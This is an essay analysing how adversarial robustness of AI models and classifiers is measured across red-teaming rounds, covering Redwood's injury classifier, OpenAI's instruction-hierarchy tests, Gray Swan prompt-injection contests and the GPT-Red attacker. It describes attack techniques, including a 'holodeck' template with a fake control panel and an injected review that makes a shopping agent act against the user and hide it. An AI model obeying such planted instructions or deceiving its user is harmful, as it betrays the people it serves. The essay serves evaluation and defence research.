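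He goes further in a later reassessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, written under the username dmz (2022). He suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of these attacks. The tool's replacements often read oddly. By the end of the rewriting example, the character hoped to "perchance encounter That Lone Wanderer". In the training data, injuries appeared in 10% of ordinary passages and 62% of tool-assisted rewrites, so such odd wording raised the odds of an injury about fifteenfold. A classifier could learn to flag that style without getting any better at recognising injuries.

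This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the time per break also doubled when contractors worked without the tool. But the final classifier had also trained on handwritten attacks, which may have had telltale signs of their own. The manual and paraphrase classifiers provide better evidence because they had never trained on tool-assisted rewrites. The share of these rewrites that got through fell steadily from the earlier classifiers to the later ones, so some of what they learned from one kind of attack carried over to another.

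The final classifier did not learn thoroughly. In a quick follow-up analysis, dmz found that at an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it would have let through more than 99% of a separate set of tool-assisted rewrites, although most such rewrites contained injuries. Training had raised its scores only a little, but even a small rise mattered because Redwood's cut-off was 0.18%.

Ziegler and colleagues don't say whether the contractors in the final test had also written training attacks. They do say that they rescaled the limit to 5% to keep the experience consistent with the earlier attacks, which would matter only to people who had used the tool before. At least some of the testers had therefore probably helped to train the final classifier, and Redwood can't claim that they were held-out attackers.

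Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied a team for the training attacks. It chose people with a background in creative writing, some understanding of AI, and patience. For example, they wrote that a character had to press a button in time to avoid being crushed, and then that time ran out. They also described blood as wine-coloured wetness. The company expected its next round of attacks on the updated model to be much harder, since the old strategies would probably fail.

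If the same contractors returned for the final test, they needed new tricks against the final classifier, which had already learned their old ones, while the old tricks still worked on the baseline. New attackers with different habits would not have had this disadvantage, and might have found the final classifier less than twice as hard to break. Ziegler told AXRP that the contractors used a handful of similar strategies and that there were almost certainly others.

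### Milder injuries count as breaks too

One of the researchers rated the severity of the breaks without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and found that they became milder as the classifiers became harder to fool. The later breaks were also more likely to imply an injury rather than describe it. In a break of the final classifier, a character who has just cut someone's throat remarks that a companion made it look easy yesterday, leaving the reader to infer an earlier victim.

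A contractor facing a tougher classifier can spend longer on a passage or make the injury vaguer, but the time per break measures only the extra time. The instructions also encouraged vagueness, because contractors were supposed to push the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious.

The doubling may therefore understate how much harder it became to find a serious break. Suppose 60% of the breaks against the baseline were serious, but only 30% of those against the final classifier. The time per serious break would then have risen from 22 minutes to 87, a fourfold increase. These percentages are invented because Redwood published no such figures, but any drop in the share of serious breaks would mean that the time per serious break more than doubled.

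A labelling mistake made the problem worse. During training, labellers could mark a passage "Unsure", and they still did so for about 20% of rewrites near the end of the collection. After a miscommunication with the labelling company, labellers in the test could answer only "Yes" or "No", and many borderline passages were counted as breaks. According to the earlier draft, pairs of labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial passages in the test, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones. If borderline passages were more common among attacks on the final classifier, as the severity ratings suggest, they shortened its measured time per break more than the baseline's.

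Ziegler told AXRP that he wished the project had used a narrow definition of injury for evaluation and a wider one for training, to leave a margin of safety. A narrow definition would also have made what counted as a break more consistent across classifiers.

Serious breaks remained possible. After the paper came out, Nate Thomas, one of its authors, used the same tool to look for severe injuries instead of borderline ones. In one passage he found, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, but the classifier assigned a 0.10% probability of injury. The search took him about 40 minutes, less than half of the invented 87 minutes. Someone who aims for severe injuries may find them faster than contractors who produce them only occasionally. But without a matching search against the baseline, we can't tell from his time whether retraining made severe breaks harder to find.

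## OpenAI's 2026 test with one workforce and three systems

Redwood fixed the hours that its contractors spent on each classifier. In a later test at OpenAI, one group attacked an old and a new model in a single campaign, but they could apparently decide when to give up, so their effort could change with the difficulty of the target.

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini, a small version of GPT-5, to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of a model's instructions. OpenAI's system message ranks highest, followed by the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user, and finally text from tools such as web search. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a developer who tells the model to tutor people in maths without revealing answers. If a user asks for the answer anyway,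 the model should offer a hint.

During training, another language model wrote messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini disobey the higher-ranking instruction. A short program checked each response, and GPT-5-Mini earned a reward for obeying.

The human attackers then faced the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with an output monitor. The monitor is a second copy of the trained model that reads each response, and an attack counts as a failure if the monitor detects a violation.

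The 127 attackers were remote workers in the United States, with qualifications from high school diplomas to PhDs. Each received ten assignments, each pairing one of the three systems with one of 19 types of task, such as keeping a PIN secret or answering only in a certain format. Nobody got the same type of task twice, so a worker who had made the original model reveal its PIN could not simply repeat the attack on the trained model, though the same general approach might still work.

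| | Original | Trained | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments counted | 271 | 265 | 268 |
| Share of assignments with a break | 36.2% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| Average attempts per assignment | 32.84 | 52.39 | 43.08 |
| Success per attempt, as published | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Assignments with a break ÷ all attempts | 0.011 | 0.0022 | 0.0016 |

The last row is calculated from the three rows above the published rate. It should match that rate if each assignment ended at its first break, but it is lower for all three systems. Guo and colleagues don't explain how they computed the published rate. They may have averaged a separate rate for each assignment, or counted several breaks in one assignment.

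### Assignment, order and blinding

Guo and colleagues don't report whether they assigned the combinations at random, in what order workers received them, or whether workers knew which system they were attacking. Redwood deliberately controlled all three, as did an earlier test at OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had forty red-teamers attack o1-preview at five settings, which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. They hid the setting, randomised the order and rotated the attackers.

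In the 2026 test, ten assignments were spread over three systems, so a typical worker probably attacked all three. The people were therefore largely the same for each system, and only their practice, fatigue, mood or expectations could differ. These differences may have biased the figures, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole fall from 36.2% to 11.7%. That fall is 1.45 on the logit scale, larger than the entire fall over the four hate-speech rounds.

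The table also accounts for only 804 assignments, although 127 workers with ten each should have produced 1,270. If the missing ones were attacks that people abandoned, the success rates are too high. The three systems have almost equal counts, though, so each probably lost a similar number. If the missing assignments were spread evenly and all failed, the rates for the original and trained models would be about 23% and 7%, still a threefold difference.

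The test was cleaner than Redwood's in one respect, because its attackers seem to have been held out from training. A language model had written the training attacks, and nothing in the paper suggests that these workers' attacks were added to the training data. However, the 19 task types appear to be the same as the 19 basic types in the training data, so the result concerns kinds of instructions that the model had practised defending.

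### More attempts against the harder model

Workers made about 20 more attempts per assignment against the trained model than against the original. Part of this increase would occur even if workers were equally patient with both models, because they usually stop once they succeed, and success takes more attempts against a model that is harder to break.

The formula for at least one break in K tries, 1 − (1 − p)^K, can separate the two causes. If workers stop at their first break or after K attempts, it gives the share of assignments with a break, and

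average attempts = share with a break ÷ p

For the original model, the table gives p = 1.1% and a limit of about 41 attempts. If workers had kept that limit against the trained model, where p is 0.22%, they would have averaged 39 attempts. They actually averaged 52, which implies a limit of about 56. So roughly 6 of the 20 extra attempts came from having fewer early successes, and the rest came from workers being willing to continue longer.

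The pay scheme encouraged this persistence. For every worker assigned to a combination of system and task, OpenAI put $30 into a pot, which was shared by everyone who broke that combination. Most combinations had 17 workers, so the pot was $510. At the average success rates, about six of the 17 would break the original model and get roughly $83 each. Only two would break the trained model, for about $255 each. With the monitor, probably only one would succeed and get most or all of the $510.

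The shared pot keeps the average reward for an assignment near $30 for both models. A flat bonus of $83 per break would have earned a worker an average of $30 for an assignment on the original model, but less than $10 for one on the trained model. Many workers would have spent their time on the original model, and the trained model would have looked more robust partly because workers were not trying very hard to break it.

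Good evidence from ordinary software security shows that attackers respond to pay. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that reports of high-value security flaws increased after Google roughly tripled its top rewards for them in July 2024. Some of the reports came from experienced participants who had shifted to more valuable targets, and others from a few very productive newcomers. OpenAI had already chosen its workers, so a bigger prize for a hard combination could change their effort but not bring in stronger attackers.

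The pot seems to have worked less well for the monitored system, where the implied limit drops back to about 45 attempts, possibly because a pot pays nothing if nobody wins. If workers succeed independently at the average rate, all 17 would fail about 29% of the time with the monitor and 12% without it. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which higher pay worked when crowd workers believed extra effort would improve their results. Workers whose attacks kept failing against the monitor may have stopped believing that.

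### Why the pot discourages sharing

OpenAI wanted to keep workers from sharing tips, because sharing would make the results overstate what each person could do alone. A worker who is the only one to break a combination earns $510, and telling one other person how to do it would cut that to $255.

The deterrent is much weaker when many people succeed. If six workers have broken a combination, each gets $85. A seventh winner lowers this to $73, so sharing a trick costs its inventor only $12. Two friends who agreed to split their earnings would gain by sharing the trick, with $146 between them instead of $85. On a combination with only one winner, they would gain nothing, since they would still have $510 between them.

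Any secret cooperation would probably have been most common on the original model, where breaks were easiest. That would have raised the original model's rate and exaggerated the gain from training. There is no sign that it happened, and the remote workers may not have known one another.

### Three times as robust, or five

The abstract of *IH-Challenge* combines this result with others, but the introduction reports that robustness, the share of assignments without a break, rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The share with a break fell threefold, from 36.2% to 11.7%. The published success rate per attempt fell nearly fourfold. The number of assignments with a break divided by the total number of attempts fell 4.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3 to 7.4 if attempts are independent.

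The rate per assignment understates the gain because workers made more attempts against the trained model. Under the simple model above, with a common limit of 41 attempts, workers would have broken the trained model in 8.7% of assignments rather than 11.7%. The original model's rate of 36.2% would then be 4.2 times as high.

Extra attempts help even an attacker who learns nothing from them, because a language model's answers vary by chance. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and a high randomness setting. Their judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests.

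The rate per attempt, by contrast, can overstate the gain. Some tasks may have been almost impossible against the trained model, and a persistent worker could add 100 failed attempts on one of them to the total. If people's later attempts are generally less productive than their earlier ones, the 4.9-fold figure is too high, and the gain at equal effort is between threefold and fivefold.

For the monitor, the bias goes the other way and makes the gain look larger. The share of assignments with a break was 39% lower with the monitor (7.1%, down from 11.7%), but workers also made fewer attempts, and the reduction per attempt was only 26%. There were just 31 breaks without the monitor and 19 with it, so chance alone could explain the difference. The published rates of 0.004 and 0.002 are rounded, so the fall before rounding could be anywhere from 1.4-fold to threefold.

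Records of each attempt would make the choice of measure less important. For tests that try a series of attack strategies in turn, *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) calculates the share of harmful goals achieved after each number of strategies. The area under the resulting curve summarises how quickly the attacks succeeded. The same curve for OpenAI's workers would allow a comparison of the systems after 10, 20 or 40 attempts each, regardless of what people did afterwards. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise recommends publishing individual attempts and failure rates at several budgets, after finding that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

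OpenAI's earlier test avoided the problem of attackers giving up by requiring 20 successful attacks at each setting, however long they took. Zaremba and colleagues report an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest. Such a quota means that settings that are easier to attack get less testing. The lowest setting got about 220 attempts and the highest about 450. With 20 successes per setting, the apparent doubling has a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 3.7 times.

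### A learning attacker and a frozen defender

Guo and colleagues also ran an automated experiment in which only the attacker changed. They froze the trained GPT-5-Mini and used a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails to attack it. They trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it each time the checking program found that the defender had broken its instructions.

The success rate started low and climbed throughout the attacker's training. In the a − r equation, r was constant, so the attacker's growing skill produced the whole rise. A developer who saw only the first and last success rates and assumed the attacker hadn't changed would conclude that the defender had become much weaker.

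The climb appears only as curves on a graph, but a separate experiment gives figures for the same effect. *CoER* (2026) studies attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task. Against one unchanged defender, an untrained attacker succeeded 38.8% of the time. This rose to 49.6% after the attacker trained on examples and to 65.7% after reinforcement learning. The total gain in attacker skill was 1.1 on the logit scale, about three-quarters of the difference between OpenAI's original and trained models in the human test. An improvement this large between two rounds would have hidden most of the benefit of OpenAI's training.

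These models learned from far more practice than a person could get, so their learning curves can't be used to estimate a human one. Guo and colleagues also don't report how much of their attacker's new skill was specific to the frozen model. They could have checked by testing versions of the attacker from different stages of training against the original GPT-5-Mini. *CoER* included such a comparison with several defenders and found that the ranking of attackers depended on the defender.

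The output monitor slowed the learning attacker considerably. The attacker's success rate was lower on all three groups of tasks, even though it could still study the same frozen model. One plausible reason is that the monitor took away useful feedback. In another experiment in *CoER*, where neither the attacker nor the defender was learning, attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time when the attacker could see the results of earlier attempts and 29.6% when it couldn't.

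### The same models against stored human attacks

The third kind of test reused long conversations from human red-teaming campaigns against OpenAI's previous models, without revising the attacks. When a user's instructions conflicted with the system message, the original GPT-5-Mini failed in 16% of these conversations and the trained version in 5%. The failure rate fell from 17% to 5% for conflicts between users and developers, and stayed at 14% for conflicts between developers and the system message.

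These comparisons are fair to both models in one important way, because the people who wrote the attacks were targeting neither. They are good evidence that training helped against existing attacks, including on tasks unlike those in the training data. The first two falls are about threefold, similar to the fall per assignment in the live test, but they start from a much lower level, probably in part because stored attacks cannot adapt to the model.

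A stored set of attacks can also stop measuring robustness gains once a model resists every attack in it. On a collection of machine-written attacks against AI agents, the trained model's score rose from 44% to 100%, so a more robust successor could not score higher. People still broke the same model in 31 of 265 assignments, though on different tasks. OpenAI's public announcement of the training method included this kind of result but not the live human test.

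The output monitor also looked less useful against the stored attacks. Against them, adding safeguards to the trained model brought at most a small gain in robustness and a larger loss in general ability, and some safeguards reduced robustness. Guo and colleagues still conclude that a monitor can be worthwhile against certain adaptive attackers, because it slowed the attacker that learned. The human test also suggests this, but it produced only 19 breaks of the monitored system, too few to be conclusive.

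## Public competitions with shifting participants

OpenAI chose its 127 workers and gave each of them ten assignments. Organisers of a public competition have much less control, because anyone can join and participants decide which models to attack and when to stop.

The security company Gray Swan hosted one such contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, for three weeks. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read during a task, such as an email or a web page. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The attacker plants a message among the existing reviews to try to make the assistant post a one-star review instead and tell the user that it posted the five-star one.

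*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made over 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To count as a break, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and keep the user from noticing. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. Requiring both widened the gap between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second check in about 53% of those cases. For Opus 4.5, the reply passed in only 24% of such cases, which implies that it carried out the action in about 2% of attempts. Attackers succeeded about 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Opus 4.5 when both conditions were required, but only about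 eight times as often when harmful actions alone were counted.

### Hidden names and free choice

Apart from GPT-5.1, which joined late, all the models faced the same crowd over the same weeks, as Redwood's four classifiers did.

Gray Swan also hid the models' names, so participants could not pick a target by reputation or start with tricks known to work on it. By default, the interface offered each person an effectively random model. People who kept the default were close to a randomly assigned group, but anyone could switch models, and those who found an anonymous model easy to break could keep attacking it.

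Participants made 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Opus 4.5. Measuring success per attempt corrects for the different totals, but not for differences in who made the attempts. The measured gap between strong and weak models is too small if the best attackers preferred hard targets, and too large if they concentrated on weak models for easy breaks.

Attack success rates also depend on the scenario. Across all models, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on agents using tools such as email, 3.1% on agents operating a computer screen, and 2.5% on coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% for computer use, 8.9% for tool use, and 8.5% overall. Its coding rate must have been below 8.5%, so its overall rate would have been higher if attackers had spent less time on coding. Three models could not process images, so they had no computer-use scenarios.

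### Fifty people and a holodeck

The 50 most active participants, about a ninth of the total, made roughly 88% of the attempts. They averaged about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for each of the other participants, and breaks were just as concentrated.

One participant used a template to tell the agent that it was inside a simulation, or "holodeck", and to give it a fake control panel whose instructions it was supposed to obey. Near-identical versions of the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, the running total of breaks rose sharply at about the time participants found templates that worked on many models.

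One participant who discovers an effective attack template can considerably change a model's attack success rate. Suppose people make 10,000 ordinary attempts on a model and succeed 2% of the time. One of them then finds a template that works half of the time and uses it 300 times. The rate rises to 3.4%, but it would have stayed at 2% if that person had not entered the contest.

Repeated attempts by the same people also make the published margins of error too small. The 95% interval for tool use runs from 4.68% to 4.96%, which is about right if some 90,000 attempts were independent. The top 50 people would have made about 1,600 of them each. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the outcomes of one person's attempts would make the interval about four times as wide.

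### Models that join late

GPT-5.1 entered the contest only in the second of its two main waves. By then, attackers had already practised on the other models and could reuse any templates they had found. The second wave also had different scenarios, which may have been easier or harder.

Suppose attackers break a model on 1% of attempts in the first wave and, after practice, on 2% in the second. With equal numbers of attempts in each wave, the model's overall break rate is 1.5%. An equally robust model that joins for the second wave has a rate of 2%, so it looks a third easier to break. The fair comparison uses only the second wave, where both models face the same people and scenarios.

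The same problem arose in an earlier Gray Swan contest, the 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge. OpenAI's o3 was added late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) warns that this may have inflated the attack success rate against it.

### Does the ranking reflect the models?

The Arena's organisers defend their ranking by pointing out that models with high attack success rates had not drawn systematically more attackers. This makes it less likely that attention alone produced the ranking, but the number of attackers is a poor measure of effort when 50 people do most of the attacking. Two models could each have 300 attackers while the ten best spent nearly all of their time on one of them.

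The models' ranking also stayed largely the same throughout the contest, which suggests that a few lucky early breaks did not decide the result. This stability is weaker evidence that attackers' choice of targets did not affect the ranking, because people who preferred certain targets in the first week may have kept preferring them. Running totals also tend to change less as they grow, even if the latest attempts alone would produce a different ranking.

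The organisers' most informative observation is that breaks accumulated at a roughly constant rate. Nobody retrained the models during the contest, so a constant rate suggests that the crowd's overall skill changed little, as the flat frozen arm did in the 20-round experiment. In that case, GPT-5.1's late arrival would have mattered little. But the rate rose for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 VL and SecAlign 70B somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because attackers had found a method and begun to reuse it.

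The size of the gap between the top and bottom models is better evidence. On the logit scale, 0.5% and 8.5% are 2.9 apart, twice the difference between OpenAI's original and trained models. The attackers didn't know the models' names, so differences in skill between those who attacked each model are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Smaller differences between models are less certain. Attack success rates were 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus's 0.5% represents about 60 breaks. If each trick produced five of them, there would be only about a dozen independent breaks, and the 95% interval for Opus would run from about 0.3% to 0.9%. Sonnet's rate is also uncertain, so the order of Opus and Sonnet could be partly luck.

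### Replaying 2,679 successful attacks

After the contest, the organisers ran a sample of successful attacks against every model. They took up to nine attacks per combination of model and scenario, which limited the influence of templates and easy scenarios. Every model faced nearly the same attacks, so participants' choices of what to attack no longer directly affected the comparison.

Opus 4.5 again had the lowest rate in the replay, at 2.5%, which supports its contest result. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest model to break in the contest by a wide margin, but its replay rate was 45%, below Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). Its last place in the contest was probably due partly to repeated successful attacks in its weakest scenarios.

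Success in the replay depended heavily on which model an attack had originally broken.

| Model originally broken | Attacks in the set | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50%, on a second try | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | At least 12% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | Above 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5; 25% to 64% on the weaker models |

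The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped design the analysis. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes attacks as transferring from robust models to weaker ones, "but not the other way around". This slightly overstates the pattern, given how Sonnet's attacks did against Opus, but the asymmetry is large. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had found a similar asymmetry with an earlier set of models.

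The a − r equation predicts this asymmetry if a stands for the strength of an attack rather than the skill of a person. An attack strong enough to break Opus will usually break weaker models too, whereas one that breaks Qwen3 VL may be too weak to break more robust models. The organisers suggest a compatible but more specific explanation, that attacks on robust models exploit basic weaknesses in how language models follow instructions, while simpler tricks also work on weak models.

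### Why weak models make a flattering replay set

Because of this asymmetry, replay results depend heavily on which models the attacks were collected from. Weak models break more often, so more of the attacks come from breaking them, and strong models resist nearly all of those. In this set, 344 attacks came from breaking Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from breaking Opus.

Opus's 2.5% rate amounts to about 67 successful replays. At least 22 came from its own 44 attacks, and at least about 18 from Sonnet's 150. These two groups made up 7% of the set but produced roughly 60% of the successes against Opus. If the set had included the same number of attacks from each of the 13 models, Opus's rate would have been at least 5%, double the published figure.

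An invented example shows how the mix of attacks in a replay set affects a comparison between model versions. A set contains 90 simple attacks, which succeed against a model 50% of the time, and 10 strong ones, which succeed 70% of the time. The overall attack success rate is 52%. The developer then retrains the model to block all the simple attacks, with no effect on the strong ones, and the rate drops to 7%. If the set had contained 90 strong attacks and 10 simple ones, the same retraining would have reduced the rate only from 68% to 63%. In both cases, an attacker who knows the strong attacks still succeeds 70% of the time.

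A set made up mostly of simple attacks also stops showing progress among the best models, as happened with OpenAI's machine-written attacks. Adding more attacks from weak models would not help.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro

The organisers also replayed the set on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part in the contest. Its rate was 16%, compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45%. Dziemian calls this "a major robustness jump".

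The comparison favours the newer model, because the set includes 344 attacks that participants had developed against the older one. The hate-speech rounds had the same selection bias. Here we can work out how much those attacks could affect the result.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45% attack success rate corresponds to about 1,206 successful attacks. In the worst case, all 344 attacks collected from Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on it again and none worked on Gemini 3 Pro. Without those attacks, the success rate would be 37% on the older model and 18% on the newer one, and the logit difference would shrink from 1.5 to just under 1.0. These attacks could therefore account for at most about a third of the apparent gain.

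A subtler bias remains because participants could try the same attack on several models. Some attacks that entered the set as breaks of another model may have been refined on Gemini 2.5 Pro first, but none could have been refined on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest. However, absence from the contest does not guarantee a low replay rate. The version of Kimi K2 without extended reasoning was also absent, and its replay rate was 35%, higher than the 30% of the reasoning version that participants had attacked.

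Gemini 3 Pro very probably does resist these attacks better than its predecessor, though nobody had revised them to suit it.

### Can one contest be compared with another?

The 2025 challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 breaks, with the models' names again hidden.

| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
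| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Target models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, including 4 in a pilot wave |
| Types of attack | Direct requests and hidden instructions | Hidden instructions only |
| Breaks ÷ attempts | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money ÷ breaks | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

The later contest's rate of 3.2% can't be soundly compared with either the 3.4% or the 27.1% published by the 2025 challenge. Comparing it with the 3.4% would suggest that agents had barely become more robust, while comparing it with the 27.1%, which covers hidden instructions alone, would suggest a huge improvement. The 27.1% counts successes per user session, and a session could include several attempts. The later contest also required attackers to satisfy the check on the agent's reply, which by itself cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate roughly in half and Opus 4.5's by about three-quarters.

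Counting the scenarios that attackers broke at least once is just as misleading. In 2025, every model failed in every scenario. In the later contest, Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios outside the pilot. However, the 2025 models received an average of about 1,860 attempts per scenario, and Opus about 320. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, attackers would break 84% of scenarios with 1,860 attempts at each, and 28% with 320. An unchanged model could therefore have appeared to improve threefold.

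To link the contests, the organisers would have needed to enter some of the 2025 models again, unchanged, under the same rules and in some of the same scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro provides only a partial link, because it was not a target in 2025 and faced just a replay of that year's attacks.

That replay set, the ART benchmark, contains 4,700 attacks. When it was new, most models failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported in its Claude Sonnet 5 system card that its recent models had nearly saturated the benchmark, and it had stopped using ART as its main test of this kind. Its models had clearly become better at resisting the 2025 attacks, but not necessarily at resisting new attacks from the same participants.

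### The promised repeats

Dziemian announced that Gray Swan planned to update the benchmark every quarter through new contests. At least one follow-up contest used 28 new scenarios and produced a replay set of 1,130 attacks dated to the first quarter of 2026. The contest's own success rates do not appear to be public, so the available results come from developers who replayed its attacks.

Anthropic marks two models in that replay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as not directly comparable with the rest because participants had attacked them in the contest. Comparing two models that were not in the contest avoids this problem. Anthropic reported such results in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 20.8% and 20.0%, so the newer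 OpenAI model was hardly better against these attacks.

After the first contest, Gray Swan gave developers the attacks on their own models so that they could train defences, but held some data back. If it did the same after the follow-up, part of the gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 could come from training on attacks very similar to those in the test.

A separate one-week bounty provides a better comparison of an old and a new model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that expert red-teamers had attacked Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 in the same contest, without knowing which was which. They succeeded on 1.41% of attempts against the older model and 0.19% against the newer one, a sevenfold drop. Each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so nobody could inflate a model's rate by reusing one template hundreds of times.

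The size of the gain still depends on which scenarios the attackers chose. The attack success rate fell from 3.3% to 0.1% in coding scenarios, but only from 0.83% to 0.35% in tool use. If everyone had concentrated on tool use, the improvement would have been little more than twofold instead of sevenfold. The red-teamers may also have known Sonnet 4.6's weaknesses from the earlier contest, even if they couldn't identify the model by name, whereas Sonnet 5 was new to them.

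Opus 4.8 was a target in both this bounty and an earlier one that Anthropic held before releasing the model. It could therefore serve as a common reference for comparing the two bounties, provided that Anthropic tested the same version with the same settings and reused some of the scenarios.

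## Machine attackers as a constant yardstick

Human attackers practise, leave and join between rounds, so an organiser cannot repeat a test with last year's crowd at last year's skill level. A language model trained to attack other models comes much closer to a constant attacker, because a developer can stop training it, store it, and run it on old and new targets in the same week. If every target gets the same scenarios and the same number of tries, a in the a − r equation is equal for both versions, so the fall in the logit of the success rate equals the gain in r.

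Some variation remains even when the attacker is frozen. The attacker still learns during a test by reading the target's replies, so it has to start each new target with an empty memory. Its success also varies by chance from run to run, so one run per target may be misleading.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI built mainly for prompt injection. Training it took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

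GPT-Red was trained through self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defender models train at the same time. The attacker controls one item that a defender will read, such as a web page or an email. It tests versions on the defender before submitting one. The attacker earns a reward if the submitted attack is valid and works, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and practised on OpenAI's models up to and including GPT-5.5.

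Success rates during self-play are as hard to interpret as those from rounds with people. In a smaller experiment, both sides improved, but the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach and recovered when the attacker found another. To separate the attacker's changes from the defender's, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of both from several stages and tested them against each other. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every copy of the defender, so they had gained general skill.

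Attackers trained against a defender that did not learn did well mainly against that defender. The same may be true of the attacker that OpenAI earlier trained against a frozen GPT-5-Mini. Such an attacker would be a poor yardstick, because a new model could defeat it just by having different weaknesses.

### Success on earlier and later models

Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on versions of GPT that had not taken part in it. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. The size of this gain is uncertain without the underlying rates, because halving the success rate from 10% to 5% is a fall of 0.7 on the logit scale, while halving it from 80% to 40% is a fall of 1.8.

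In another test, GPT-Red attacked each model from scratch, beginning with GPT-5.3. Its success rate per try fell with every release. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a rate of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, about 18 times lower than the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol a few months earlier.

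### GPT-Red was not a held-out attacker

OpenAI used GPT-Red to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training and continued the approach with Astra. Earlier versions of GPT-Red wrote attacks for earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). Either way, every model in the second test had trained on attacks by GPT-Red or one of its predecessors, and the later models had faced the stronger versions.

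GPT-Red was also more familiar with the older models, having practised on GPT-5.5 but never on GPT-5.6. A human attacker who has spent months on one model is in the same position when its replacement arrives. In both cases, the fall in the attacker's success rate overstates the general gain in robustness.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out several collections of tasks and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test, which is good evidence that the training carried over to harder attacks and new tasks. But GPT-Red wrote both the training and test attacks, so GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist patterns specific to GPT-Red.

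OpenAI took half of the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that had supplied no training data. If Astra did much better on the other half, the difference would suggest how much of its gain depended on familiar attackers.

Attacks written by people suggest that GPT-Red overstates the gains. In the replay of Gray Swan's contest attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly more robust than GPT-5.5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) also gives results for the two less capable versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. The table compares them with the GPT-Red results that TechRepublic reports.

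| Version of GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red: success per try | Attacks by people: at least one success in 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

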